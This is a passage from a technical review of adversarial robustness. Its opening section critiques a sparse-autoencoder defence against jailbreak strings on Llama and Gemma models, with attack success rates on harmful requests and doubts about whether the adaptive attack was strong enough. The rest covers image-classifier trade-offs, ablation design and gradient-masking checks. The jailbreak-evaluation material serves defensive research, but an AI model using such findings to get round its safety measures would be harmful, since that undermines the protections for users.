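When the attacker optimises against the model in use, the average success rate falls from 59.4% without the autoencoder to 23.2% with it. The reduction is large, but the last two columns give reason to doubt the attack. An attacker who knows about the autoencoder can always reuse a string made on the plain model, so a competent adaptive attack should do at least as well as a transferred one. The adaptive attack here did worse on both Llama models, and on Llama 8B it succeeded less often (14.2%) than sending the request with no string at all (26.1%).

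If an attacker uses the most successful of the three options against each defended model, the average success rate is about 27%. A careful attacker would succeed more often, because they could choose the best option for each request.

### Is the search failing or is the model robust?

Saiyed and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain their results, because the autoencoder is differentiable and the attack computes gradients through it. But these gradients can still guide the attack poorly, because an inactive feature has a slope of zero, so the gradient does not show which of the thousands of inactive features a different string would activate.

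The paper's measurements of the attack are consistent with this. On Llama 8B, the autoencoder raised the average cosine similarity between successive gradients from 0.50 to 0.80, and the attack's loss was 31% higher. The paper calls this stagnation. A search could stagnate either because few successful strings exist or because the gradient does not lead to them.

The gradient-free attack could have separated the two explanations, but it was too weak. Its average success rate fell from 20.4% on the plain models to 9.8% on the defended ones. However, the plain models gave harmful answers to 30.9% of the requests with no string added, so the attack's strings made the requests less successful.

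Saiyed and colleagues also ran the gradient-based attack for three times as long on 50 requests. When strings made on the plain models were transferred to the defended ones, their success rate fell from 10% to 4% on Gemma 9B and stayed at 34% on Llama 8B. But when strings made on the defended Llama model were transferred to the plain one, their success rate rose from 24% to 64%, so the shorter search had evidently ended while the strings were still improving. Saiyed and colleagues do not report how well the longer search does against the defended model itself.

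The paper's explanation for why attack strings transfer between models, that they activate overlapping features, also needs a caveat. Strings from different models had an average feature overlap of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 between attack strings and random text. But random texts overlapped with each other almost as much, at 0.33, so the attack strings are hardly more alike than random texts are, though they clearly differ from random text.

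The autoencoder's benefit against 1,500 ready-made attack prompts depended on how the researchers identified harmful answers. With one classifier, the average attack success rate was 23.2% without the autoencoder and 16.0% with it. With a second classifier, the rates were 44.8% and 41.4%, a difference within the margin of error. A simple check for refusal phrases showed no improvement.

### Sparsity, depth and lost capability

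Sparser autoencoders blocked more of the strings made on the plain model. On Gemma 9B, the strings' success rate was 0.9% with 11 active features, 3.2% with 36, 14.4% with 68, 15.6% with 138 and 21.2% with 310. On Llama 8B, it was 0.5% with 32 or 64 active features and 2.3% with 128 or 256.

All these attacks were transferred, meaning they were made without knowledge of the autoencoder. In the main experiment on Gemma 9B, attack strings made using the defended model succeeded four times as often as transferred ones, so the trend might be quite different under an adaptive attack. On Llama 8B, the choice of autoencoder also mattered more than its sparsity. The main experiment used a different autoencoder at the same layer, and 22.5% of transferred strings succeeded.

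The autoencoder's position in the network also had a strong effect. The table gives the success rate of transferred strings with the autoencoder at different layers. Without the autoencoder, the rates were 49.5% for Llama 8B and 58.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, a seventh model that Saiyed and colleagues used to study layer depth.

| Layer | Llama 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5% | 31.6% |
| 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
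| 11 | 0.9% | 11.0% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 16.2% |
| 19 | 0.5% | 32.4% |
| 23 | 7.3% | 59.6% |
| 27 | 6.0% | 53.7% |

Late layers gave the least protection, and almost none on Qwen. Gemma 9B followed roughly the same pattern, from 0.9% at layer 5 to 51.4% at layer 35. One possible reason is that in late layers the model's answer is already largely fixed, and a good reconstruction preserves it.

Saiyed and colleagues recommend placing the autoencoder at intermediate layers as the best balance between robustness and normal behaviour. Their evidence on normal behaviour is how often harmful requests succeed with no adversarial string added. This rate was 12.2% with the autoencoder at layer 5 of Gemma 9B, compared with 1.8% at layer 19 in the main experiment. At layer 27 of Llama 8B it was 23.9%, above the plain model's 18.8%.

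That measure cannot detect a loss of capability, because a model that produces nonsense gives no harmful answers and would score perfectly. The risk is greatest for the sparsest autoencoders, since 11 active features are unlikely to reconstruct 3,584 activations accurately. The study includes no standard test of knowledge, reasoning or writing, so it is unknown how much the defence degrades the model in ordinary use. The study also has no control that disturbs h by the same amount without making it sparse, such as adding random noise as large as the reconstruction error, so the protection could come from damaging the activations in general rather than from sparsity.

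### What the sparsity was added to

The winner-take-all layers were part of the network throughout training, which let them interfere with both adversarial training and the attacks used for testing. MeanSparse avoids the first problem because it adds its operator after the base network has been trained. Its failure was much less severe for the same reason. The adapted attack removed the operator's apparent gain but left the base network's robustness largely intact.

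The winner-take-all network had no robustness without adversarial training, and MeanSparse was designed to be used with it. Only the sparse autoencoders may show that sparsity can provide protection by itself, since Saiyed and colleagues added them to models without any adversarial training of their own. But those models had already learned to refuse many harmful requests, so the autoencoder could preserve this existing behaviour, whereas an ordinary image classifier has no comparable defence. The study did not include an adversarially trained language model for comparison, and its adaptive attack was sometimes less effective than no attack. The autoencoders reduced the success rates of the attacks tested, but they have not yet been tested with the kind of evaluation that overturned the other two results.

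## What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Networks that resist attacks usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 against PGD at several l-infinity budgets. Clean accuracy fell from 92.20% with ordinary training to 89.64% at 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. At the largest budget, using ordinary images for half of each training batch raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points.

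With very little training data, adversarial training can improve clean accuracy instead of reducing it. This happened on small subsets of MNIST, where the perturbed digits served as useful extra data. As the training set grew, the improvement shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial task in which robustness unavoidably lowers clean accuracy. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the d other inputs comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

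With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak input predicts the label correctly 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 inputs has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.06 can move the mean of every weak input from 0.03y to −0.03y, which gives their average the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same budget can't flip the first input, because that input is always 1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the first input is therefore 95% accurate with or without this attack.

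A classifier can also combine the two sources, but at a poor exchange rate. Suppose for simplicity that the average is always right on clean data. The sources then disagree on 5% of clean examples, and the average is right on all of them. Under attack they disagree on 95% of examples, and the average is wrong on all of those. Nothing in the inputs distinguishes the two situations. If the classifier follows the average in a share q of disagreements, then

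clean accuracy = 95% + q · 5%

robust accuracy = 95% − q · 95%

In this task, each extra point of clean accuracy lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% can have at most 19%. Tsipras and colleagues proved these limits for every possible classifier, so neither more data nor a better regulariser can exceed them.

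They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that separate 5s from 7s in MNIST. Adversarial training put no weight on pixels that correlate weakly with the label, and it reduced the l1 norm of the weights from 41.08 to 13.69. An ordinary classifier trained on only a few strongly correlated pixels was even more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding less correlated pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness. This fits Guo and colleagues' results for sparse linear classifiers under l-infinity attacks.

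### Predictive but fragile features

Photographs may contain many such weak inputs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any number computed from the image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and a useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can remove or reverse that correlation within the budget. Ordinary training makes no distinction between robust and non-robust features. To test whether non-robust features really predict the class, they built a new training set:

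1. Take a CIFAR-10 image, say of a dog, and pick a class at random, say cat.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label it "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on the unmodified test set.

The new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% by guessing. The perturbations must contain patterns that help identify real cats, although traces of robust features in them could explain a small part of the result. In a stricter version, accuracy was still 43.7%, even though each class had one fixed replacement label, so relying on the visible dog would give the wrong answer at test time.

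If fragile features carry this much information, a network that has to ignore them will lose some clean accuracy. The experiment doesn't show how much, because robust features may carry some of the same information. Ilyas and colleagues also describe tasks with fragile features where a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training doesn't find one.

### How much of the cost comes from data and training

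Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image datasets are of this more favourable kind. They measured the l-infinity distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes and found a minimum of 0.212 within the training set and 0.220 between test and training images. Two images that each move by the usual budget of 0.031 come at most 0.062 closer, so they can't meet. A classifier could therefore correctly classify all these images and every perturbed version within the budget. In the artificial task, the classes overlap.

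Their proof constructs such a classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closest member. If the classes are at least 2r apart, its scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r near the data, and no perturbation smaller than r changes a correct answer.

The separation is less reassuring than it sounds. Two images are at least 0.212 apart in l-infinity distance if just one of their 3,072 values differs by that much, so even very similar photographs are usually this far apart. The constructed classifier also needs to know every possible image of each class, not just the training images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any dataset size, there are families of two-class tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and a simple method learns to classify clean data perfectly, but every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy.

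Yang and colleagues' training results are better evidence that the loss of clean accuracy can be reduced. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93.5% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images, so it had enough capacity to fit attacked images but generalised poorly to new ones. Dropout reduced this gap. On photographs of house numbers, it raised one robust network's clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. The effect on CIFAR-10 was smaller. With plain adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy there by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

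More data might also reduce the loss of clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proposes robust self-training, which adds extra images and uses an ordinary network to label them. Yang and colleagues tried a version without extra images, which did no better overall than adversarial training. It reached 83.87% clean and 41.75% robust accuracy, while adversarial training reached 83.51% and 43.51%, so any large benefit would have to come from the added data.

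Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, update only about 5% of a pretrained network's parameters, those with the largest gradients on attacked images. They compared this with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a network through small added matrices. On a vision transformer trained for CIFAR-10, their method was more accurate by 3.04 points on clean images and 2.83 points under 20-step PGD. It was also more robust than full adversarial training under all four attacks they used.

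### The gap across 186 robust models

RobustBench lists each robust model's clean accuracy but not what an ordinary network would achieve. In July 2026 Bunzel calculated the difference for all 186 models on the leaderboard, using several baselines. The table gives the mean loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Loss against best ordinary model | Loss against same or similar architecture | Loss against same architecture only |
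|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) |

Several figure captions in the paper contradict its tables. According to one caption, every robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 64% or less, but the mean in the tables is 87.49%.

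The best ordinary models often have different architectures from the robust ones, so the first comparison mixes the accuracy lost to robustness with the effect of architecture. Matching the architecture is fairer, but Bunzel found published accuracies for the exact architecture of only 90 models. For another 94 he used a related architecture as a proxy, such as WideResNet-40-8 for the much larger WideResNet-70-16.

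Using proxy baselines makes little difference on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it seems to inflate the loss in clean accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy and a listed loss of 20.21 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%, the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The comparable WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss 5.6 points. The mean loss of 13.96 points, which excludes proxies, is therefore more trustworthy than the 17.47 points obtained with them, though it covers only ten models.

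Other choices make the loss in clean accuracy look too small. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 used extra training data, which would have helped an ordinary network too. The ImageNet baselines use the original training recipes, although better ones are available.

The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 93.65% clean accuracy, well above the mean for all 98 models. Clean and robust accuracy can rise together across published models, probably because larger networks and more data improve both. The trade-off is clearest when the network and data stay the same and only the strength of the defence changes.

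### Methods with an adjustable balance

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made that strength an explicit setting. They start from the identity

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but an attacker can push into another class. A network with 87.30% clean and 47.04% robust accuracy has a clean error of 12.70% and a boundary error of 40.26%. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

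minimise L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + d))

Here f(x) is the network's prediction for image x, and L measures how far apart its two arguments are. The first term favours correct predictions, and the second favours predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they are correct. The second term doesn't use the label y, so it also works on unlabelled images. Raising β shifts the balance towards robustness.

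The budget used in plain adversarial training is also adjustable. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a separate network for each of several budgets. The table combines their results with those of Zhang and colleagues. Both studies used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 20-step PGD at a budget of about 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
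|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| TRADES, β = 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| TRADES, β = 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |
| Adversarial training at 1/255 | 93.09% | 20.50% |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 91.11% | 28.68% |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 88.51% | 36.57% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% |

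The more robust a network already is, the more clean accuracy it loses for each further point of robust accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 gains 6.4 points of robust accuracy for each clean point lost, while raising it from 3 to 5 gains less than half a point. The ratio of robust accuracy gained to clean accuracy lost therefore can't be used to rank two methods unless they are at similar places on their curves of robust against clean accuracy. It is safer to train several networks with each method and compare the whole curves, or at least to compare networks with equal clean accuracy.

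At about 91% clean accuracy the two methods are close, and at about 84% TRADES is ahead by 6.6 points. Some of the difference may come from other training choices, because different teams trained the networks. Hou and Liu cite a 2020 study by Gowal and colleagues, which found that plain adversarial training with an adjusted budget can match the trade-off of TRADES. Reimplementing a method can also change its results considerably. One of Hou and Liu's own TRADES baselines has 91.49% clean accuracy and 3.31% robust accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues measured 26.53% robust accuracy at almost the same clean accuracy.

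Hou and Liu propose a single network that can move along the curve after training. It takes the expected attack size as an extra input and uses it to rescale its internal signals. They report 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% robust accuracy at 8/255, which looks like a large advance on the table. However, the two figures come from different settings, the first with the network set for no attack and the second with it set for 8/255. Someone who doesn't know whether an image has been attacked has to pick one:

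| Attack size given to the network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.85% | 11.68% |
| 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% |

The second setting still beats the paper's adversarially trained network on both measures, by 3.4 and 2.1 points. It also nearly matches the 2019 TRADES result at β = 1.

The best trade-off between clean and robust accuracy depends on how common attacks are. Hou and Liu's ordinary network has 95.09% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Suppose all mistakes are equally bad and every attack has size 8/255. A network adversarially trained at 8/255 then makes fewer mistakes than the ordinary one only if attackers perturb more than about 20% of images. For training at 1/255, the threshold is about 9%.

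### The defences side by side

The next table gives results for contractive penalties, noise, sparsity and adversarial training. Only rows with the same letter can be compared, because they share a dataset, a measure of robustness and an attack. A negative loss means clean accuracy rose.

| Group | Data and test | Defence | Clean points lost | Robustness without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
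| A | MNIST, average distortion, 2014 attack | Layer-by-layer contractive penalty | 0.4 | 0.087 → 0.102 |
| A | | Gaussian input noise | 0.2 | 0.087 → 0.095 |
| B | CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD, 0.031 | Penalty on response to Gaussian noise | 0.65 | about 0% → 0.15% |
| B | | Input-gradient penalty | −0.05 | about 0% → 0% |
| B | | Adversarial training | 7.99 | about 0% → 47.04% |
| B | | TRADES, β = 6 | 10.37 | about 0% → 56.61% |
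| C | CIFAR-10, 10-step PGD, 0.031 | Input-gradient penalty | 13.07 | 0% → 21.32% |
| C | | Adversarial training | 10.30 | 0% → 43.51% |
| C | | TRADES, β = 6 | 9.35 | 0% → 48.58% |
| D | Imagenette, DeepFool distance | Noise in hidden layers, with Jacobian penalty | −1.41 | 2.57% → 4.21% |
| D | | Adversarial training | 2.46 | 2.57% → 4.82% |
| E | ImageNet, AutoAttack, 4/255 | Input-gradient penalty | 6.41 | 0% → 51.58% |
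| E | | Adversarial training | 6.99 | 0% → 56.12% |
| F | CIFAR-10, averaged-gradient attack, about 8/255 | Winner-take-all activations | 3.6 | 0% → 0% |
| G | CIFAR-10, best known attack, 8/255 | MeanSparse on an adversarially trained network | 0.08 | 73.71% → 73.10% |

The baseline is an ordinary network except in groups D and G. In both rows of D, it is the network with only a Jacobian penalty, and in G it is the adversarially trained network. Group B comes from Zhang and colleagues and group C from Yang and colleagues.

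The ranking is clearest in Group C, where the gradient penalty loses more clean accuracy than either form of adversarial training and gains less than half as much robustness. The penalties look even worse in Group B, but they were probably too weak to have much effect, since they lost almost no clean accuracy. Finlay and Oberman's gradient penalty did much better than either group suggests, with 91.0% clean and 41.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so results from a single setting can badly understate what a penalty can do.

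In group E, the penalised network is slightly more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained one but less robust, so these two rows alone don't show which method is better. But adversarial training also did better on both measures than a stronger penalty on the same network, which gave about 76.3% clean and 52.48% robust accuracy. At equal clean accuracy, adversarial training leads by about four points of robust accuracy.

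Group D is the most favourable to noise, which comes fairly close to adversarial training in robustness and has 3.9 points more clean accuracy. But that robustness was measured with DeepFool, a weak attack that greatly overestimated some distances in the same study. In groups F and G, clean accuracy drops only slightly, but no robustness gain remained under stronger attacks.

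## How ablation identifies the component responsible for robustness

Many defences combine several parts, and the robust accuracy of the whole does not show which part produced it. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part and measure what changes. Sometimes the result is simple. Removing the sparse operator from MeanSparse, for example, left a network at least as robust under the best known attack. More often the parts affect each other, and the result depends on which combinations the researchers test and how strong their attacks are.

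### Removing, adding and combining parts

Let R(AB) be the robust accuracy of a method with components A and B, R(A) and R(B) its robust accuracy with only A and only B, and R(0) its robust accuracy with neither.

Removing A from the full method gives the drop in robustness, R(AB) − R(B). A large drop means that A is necessary when B is present. If the drop is zero, either A does nothing or B can provide the same robustness without it. Adding A to an undefended network gives the gain R(A) − R(0), which tests whether A alone is sufficient for robustness.

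Testing every combination also reveals the interaction:

interaction = R(AB) − R(A) − R(B) + R(0)

A positive interaction means that the components' combined gain exceeds the sum of their separate gains, and a negative one means that those gains overlap. In the 2014 experiment with a contractive penalty and Gaussian noise, the interaction was −0.002, close to zero.

Two invented cases show how misleading a single design can be:

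| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Drop if either is removed | Gain if either is added alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Both are needed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50 | 0 | +50 |

Testing two components only by removing them one at a time would make both look useless if either alone is enough for robustness, and testing them only by adding them one at a time would do the same if robustness requires both.

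With k components there are 2ᵏ combinations, so six components need 64 trained networks. If all of them are available, the Shapley value divides the total gain between the components. It averages the gain from adding component i over every order in which the components could be added:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! · (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] · [ R(S and i) − R(S) ]

S runs over every set of components that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The components' values always add up to the total gain. With two components, each one's value is its gain when added alone plus half the interaction. Each component gets 25 points in both invented cases, so Shapley values alone can't distinguish the cases and should be reported together with the interaction.

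### Robust early-bird tickets

Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*, used pruning to make adversarial training faster for BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. A "ticket" is a part of a network that trains well without the rest. Their method has three steps:

1. Train BERT adversarially for a fraction of one pass through the data, with an adjustable importance score on each attention head and each internal neuron. An l1 penalty pushes these scores towards zero.
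2. Remove the heads and neurons with the lowest scores.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their original pretrained values and train them in the ordinary way, without attacks.

In one test, Xi and colleagues removed a sixth of the attention heads and 40% of the neurons from a model that labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They attacked it with TextFooler, which replaces the most important words in a review with synonyms.

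| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.8% | 63.8% |
| Without the adversarial loss | 92.0% | 6.4% |
| Without the sparsity regulariser | 87.5% | 31.2% |
| Random pruning, average of five runs | 91.1% | 6.2% |
| Unpruned BERT, ordinary training | 92.05% | 11.8% |

The full method reaches 63.8% accuracy. Removing the adversarial loss lowers it by 57.4 points, and removing the regulariser lowers it by 32.6. These drops add up to 90 points, more than the full method's accuracy, so they cannot be read as each component's share of it. Part of the robustness needs both components, so both drops include it.

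The interaction can only be estimated, because Xi and colleagues did not test a version with neither component. That version would prune by importance scores learned without attacks or a penalty. If random pruning stands in for it, the interaction is 63.8 − 31.2 − 6.4 + 6.2 = 32.4 points, and the Shapley values are 41.2 points for the adversarial loss and 16.4 for the regulariser. Nearly all of the regulariser's value is its half of the interaction, since adding it without the adversarial loss gains only 0.2 points.

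The choice of stand-in for the version with neither the adversarial loss nor the regulariser can change the conclusion. On AG News, a set of news articles, accuracy under attack was 41.0% for the full method, 31.0% without the adversarial loss and 31.2% without the regulariser. The interaction between the two components is −1.8 points if the stand-in is random pruning (19.4%) and +7.4 points if it is unpruned BERT (28.6%).

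The same paper contains one complete two-by-two experiment, on how to choose what to prune. Layer-wise pruning removes the same share from every layer, while global pruning removes the least important parts wherever they are. The table shows accuracy under attack on IMDB.

| | Heads pruned by layer | Heads pruned globally |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons pruned by layer | 1.2% | 35.4% |
| Neurons pruned globally | 56.0% | 63.8% |

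Clean accuracy stayed between 91.4% and 91.7%, which makes the comparison unusually fair. Pruning the heads globally rather than by layer raises robustness by 34.2 points when the neurons are pruned by layer, but by only 7.8 points in the full method, an interaction of −26.4 points. A study that only removed components from the full method would have found just the 7.8-point effect and greatly underrated global pruning of the heads.

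### Controls for a fair ablation

Even a complete set of combinations can mislead if the networks differ in other ways. Several controls reduce that risk:

- **Retune after each removal.** Settings that suit the full method may be wrong for the reduced one, and the drop then includes the damage from bad settings. In the ImageNet activation swap, for instance, the ReLU network had a penalty strong enough to ruin its clean accuracy.
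- **Match clean accuracy.** A network that makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs will also make more under attack. Without the sparsity regulariser, BERT lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy on IMDB. The full method keeps about 70% of its clean accuracy under attack, so this loss would explain only about 3 of the 32.6 points.
- **Repeat over seeds.** Training runs differ by chance, and so do test samples. With the 500 reviews that Xi and colleagues attacked, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 2 points near 64%.
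- **Vary the dose.** BERT's robustness first rose and then fell sharply as Xi and colleagues pruned more of it. A single comparison between "on" and "off" could have shown a benefit or a loss, depending on the amount.
- **Use a placebo.** Random pruning also makes the network smaller, but it ignores the importance scores. It left 6.2% accuracy under attack, so the benefit came from which parts were removed and not from having fewer of them.

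Removing a component can also change an attack's effective strength. In *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026) studied a small simulated quantum classifier that detects tampering with power-grid measurements and includes a module that scales down the inputs. For a fixed change to the physical measurements, the module seemed to improve robustness. But removing it raised the upper limit on how strongly a change could affect the encoder, the classifier's first stage, from about 3.1 to 8. When Friedewald and colleagues adjusted the attack budgets to equalise this limit, the version without the module did better.

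Both comparisons are legitimate. The fixed physical budget matters to someone defending a power grid, while the adjusted budget is closer to a test of whether the classifier behind the module has become more robust. Neither establishes that the module causes robustness, partly because the first test also tampered with untouched examples but still counted "untouched" as the correct answer for them. Friedewald and colleagues also proved that another component, a regulariser, has exactly zero gradient with respect to some of the parameters it might seem to train. Such a proof requires no training runs and can rule out a proposed mechanism before anyone tests it.

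### How a weak attack credits the wrong component

None of these controls helps if the attack is too weak. Suppose component A really makes a network less sensitive, while component B only hides its gradients:

| Version | Accuracy under a weak attack | Accuracy under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70% | 45% |
| A only | 45% | 45% |
| B only | 60% | 0% |

Under the strong attack, A accounts for all of the robustness. Under the weak attack, B looks like the main source, because removing B lowers robustness by 25 points and removing A lowers it by 10. Repeating the weak-attack ablation with more seeds would only make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

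In 2017, Nayebi and Ganguli trained networks whose units operate where their activation function is flat. They took the idea from biological neurons, which often respond like switches. For a sigmoid unit with output h, their penalty was h(1 − h), which is small when h is close to 0 or 1. The contractive penalty of Rifai and colleagues multiplies the square of this factor by the squared weights. Because Nayebi and Ganguli's penalty leaves out the weights, training can lower it by making the weights larger, which pushes the units further into the flat regions.

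The networks classified MNIST digits, and the attack was FGSM with a budget of 0.25. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

| Training | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6%, 0% | 98.1%, 0.41% | 99.35%, 5.62% |
| Adversarial, with FGSM | 92.27%, 81.71% | 92.29%, 91.04% | 99.32%, 83.83% |
| Saturation penalty | 97.01%, 94.43% | 95.24%, 94.59% | 99.33%, 98.45% |

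The comparison with ordinary training is already an ablation of the penalty, which seems to account for more than 90 points in every network. Nayebi and Ganguli attributed the result to the saturated units, a flat relationship between inputs and outputs, and weights with a few very large values. They also reported robustness to stronger iterative attacks.

Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017) offered a simpler explanation in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They trained similar networks and found that more than 98% of the entries in the input gradient were exactly zero. For 97.9% of images, every entry was zero, so FGSM did not change these images at all.

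The cause was rounding. If a sigmoid unit receives an input of 40, its output differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is too little for ordinary computer arithmetic to register. The computed slope h(1 − h) is then zero. Dividing the input by ten gives an output of 0.982 and a slope of 0.018, while the unit still counts as switched on. Brendel and Bethge used this trick only to compute the gradient, then applied the resulting perturbation to the original, unaltered network:

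| Saturated network | Clean accuracy | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with the corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

For the ReLU network, they scaled down the final scores instead. They also varied the scaling of the sigmoid units, and the attack became less successful as more gradient entries became zero. This relationship makes it hard to attribute the attack's failures to anything other than the missing gradients.

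Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would defeat the original networks. But their experiment shows that the penalty caused the high accuracy under FGSM by disabling FGSM, which the ablation had not revealed.

### Checks for gradient masking

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used checklist, recommends several tests whose outcome is predictable if the gradients are sound. Gradient-based attacks should succeed at least as often as gradient-free ones, because they use more information, and more often than perturbations transferred from another network. The checklist recommends comparing success on each example, because an attack with a higher average success rate can still fail on images where the supposedly weaker attack works.

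Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, applied the gradient-free test to models that classify an input by its similarity to training examples. Their attack, SPSA, estimates the slope of the loss by measuring the loss after small random changes to the input. Most of the models passed, but for a group of fast approximations based on the Laplacian kernel (a measure of similarity), SPSA reduced accuracy well below the level left by white-box attacks. Yadav and colleagues therefore warn that the white-box figures may overstate those models' robustness.

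*Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of attacks on an object detector, uses the transfer test. Transferred perturbations had almost no effect, while white-box attacks had a strong effect, which the paper takes as evidence against masking. The argument is reasonable but depends on which network produced the transferred perturbations. Perturbations from a very different model may fail whether or not the defended model masks its gradients, so the checklist recommends a substitute as similar as possible to the defended model. *Fluently Lying* did not include gradient-free attacks or the complete AutoAttack.

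Another common check is to run the attack for longer. In *MemLoss* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network had 52.23% accuracy after 40 steps of PGD at 8/255 and 52.10% after 1,000, so the attack had converged. But this check alone would not have exposed the saturated networks, because extra steps have no effect when every gradient entry is zero.

Testing with very large perturbations reveals that kind of failure. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an l-infinity budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the classifier can do no better than guess. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so accuracy should fall to zero, and the attack is broken if it doesn't.

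*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports such a failure in networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Three convolutional networks kept some accuracy even when the perturbation had no size limit, because the gradients had again been rounded to zero. A different loss function fixed the attack. These networks had ordinary training and no defence, so researchers should check the baseline in an ablation too. A baseline that looks robust by accident makes the component under test look less useful than it is.

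Adversarially trained baselines need the same care. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, cites work by Li and colleagues in which some training settings caused gradient masking in TRADES and inflated its measured robustness. It also concludes that no single procedure for detecting masking yet covers every kind of system.

The last check is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against the specific defence. The paper on Sabre, a 2024 defence, reported ablations of its non-core components but treated gradient-free and adaptive attacks as out of scope. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke Sabre after fixing one line of its code. An ablation run with the original attacks could not have revealed the problem, because the same error affected the measurements.

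### VOneNet, one component at a time

An unusually thorough ablation comes from Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. They replaced the first block of a ResNet-50 with a model of V1, the first area of the brain's cortex to process images. This front end has three stages:

1. A fixed bank of filters detects edges and stripes of various sizes and orientations. The mix of filters follows measurements from monkeys.
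2. Half of the channels imitate "simple" cells, which act like ReLUs, and half imitate "complex" cells, which respond to a pattern regardless of its exact position.
3. Gaussian noise is added to every signal, with a variance equal to the signal's strength. The noise stays on during both training and testing.

The rest of the network trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. Average accuracy under white-box attacks rose from 16.4% to 51.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.7%. The attacks used small l-infinity budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255, so these figures are not comparable with results at 4/255.

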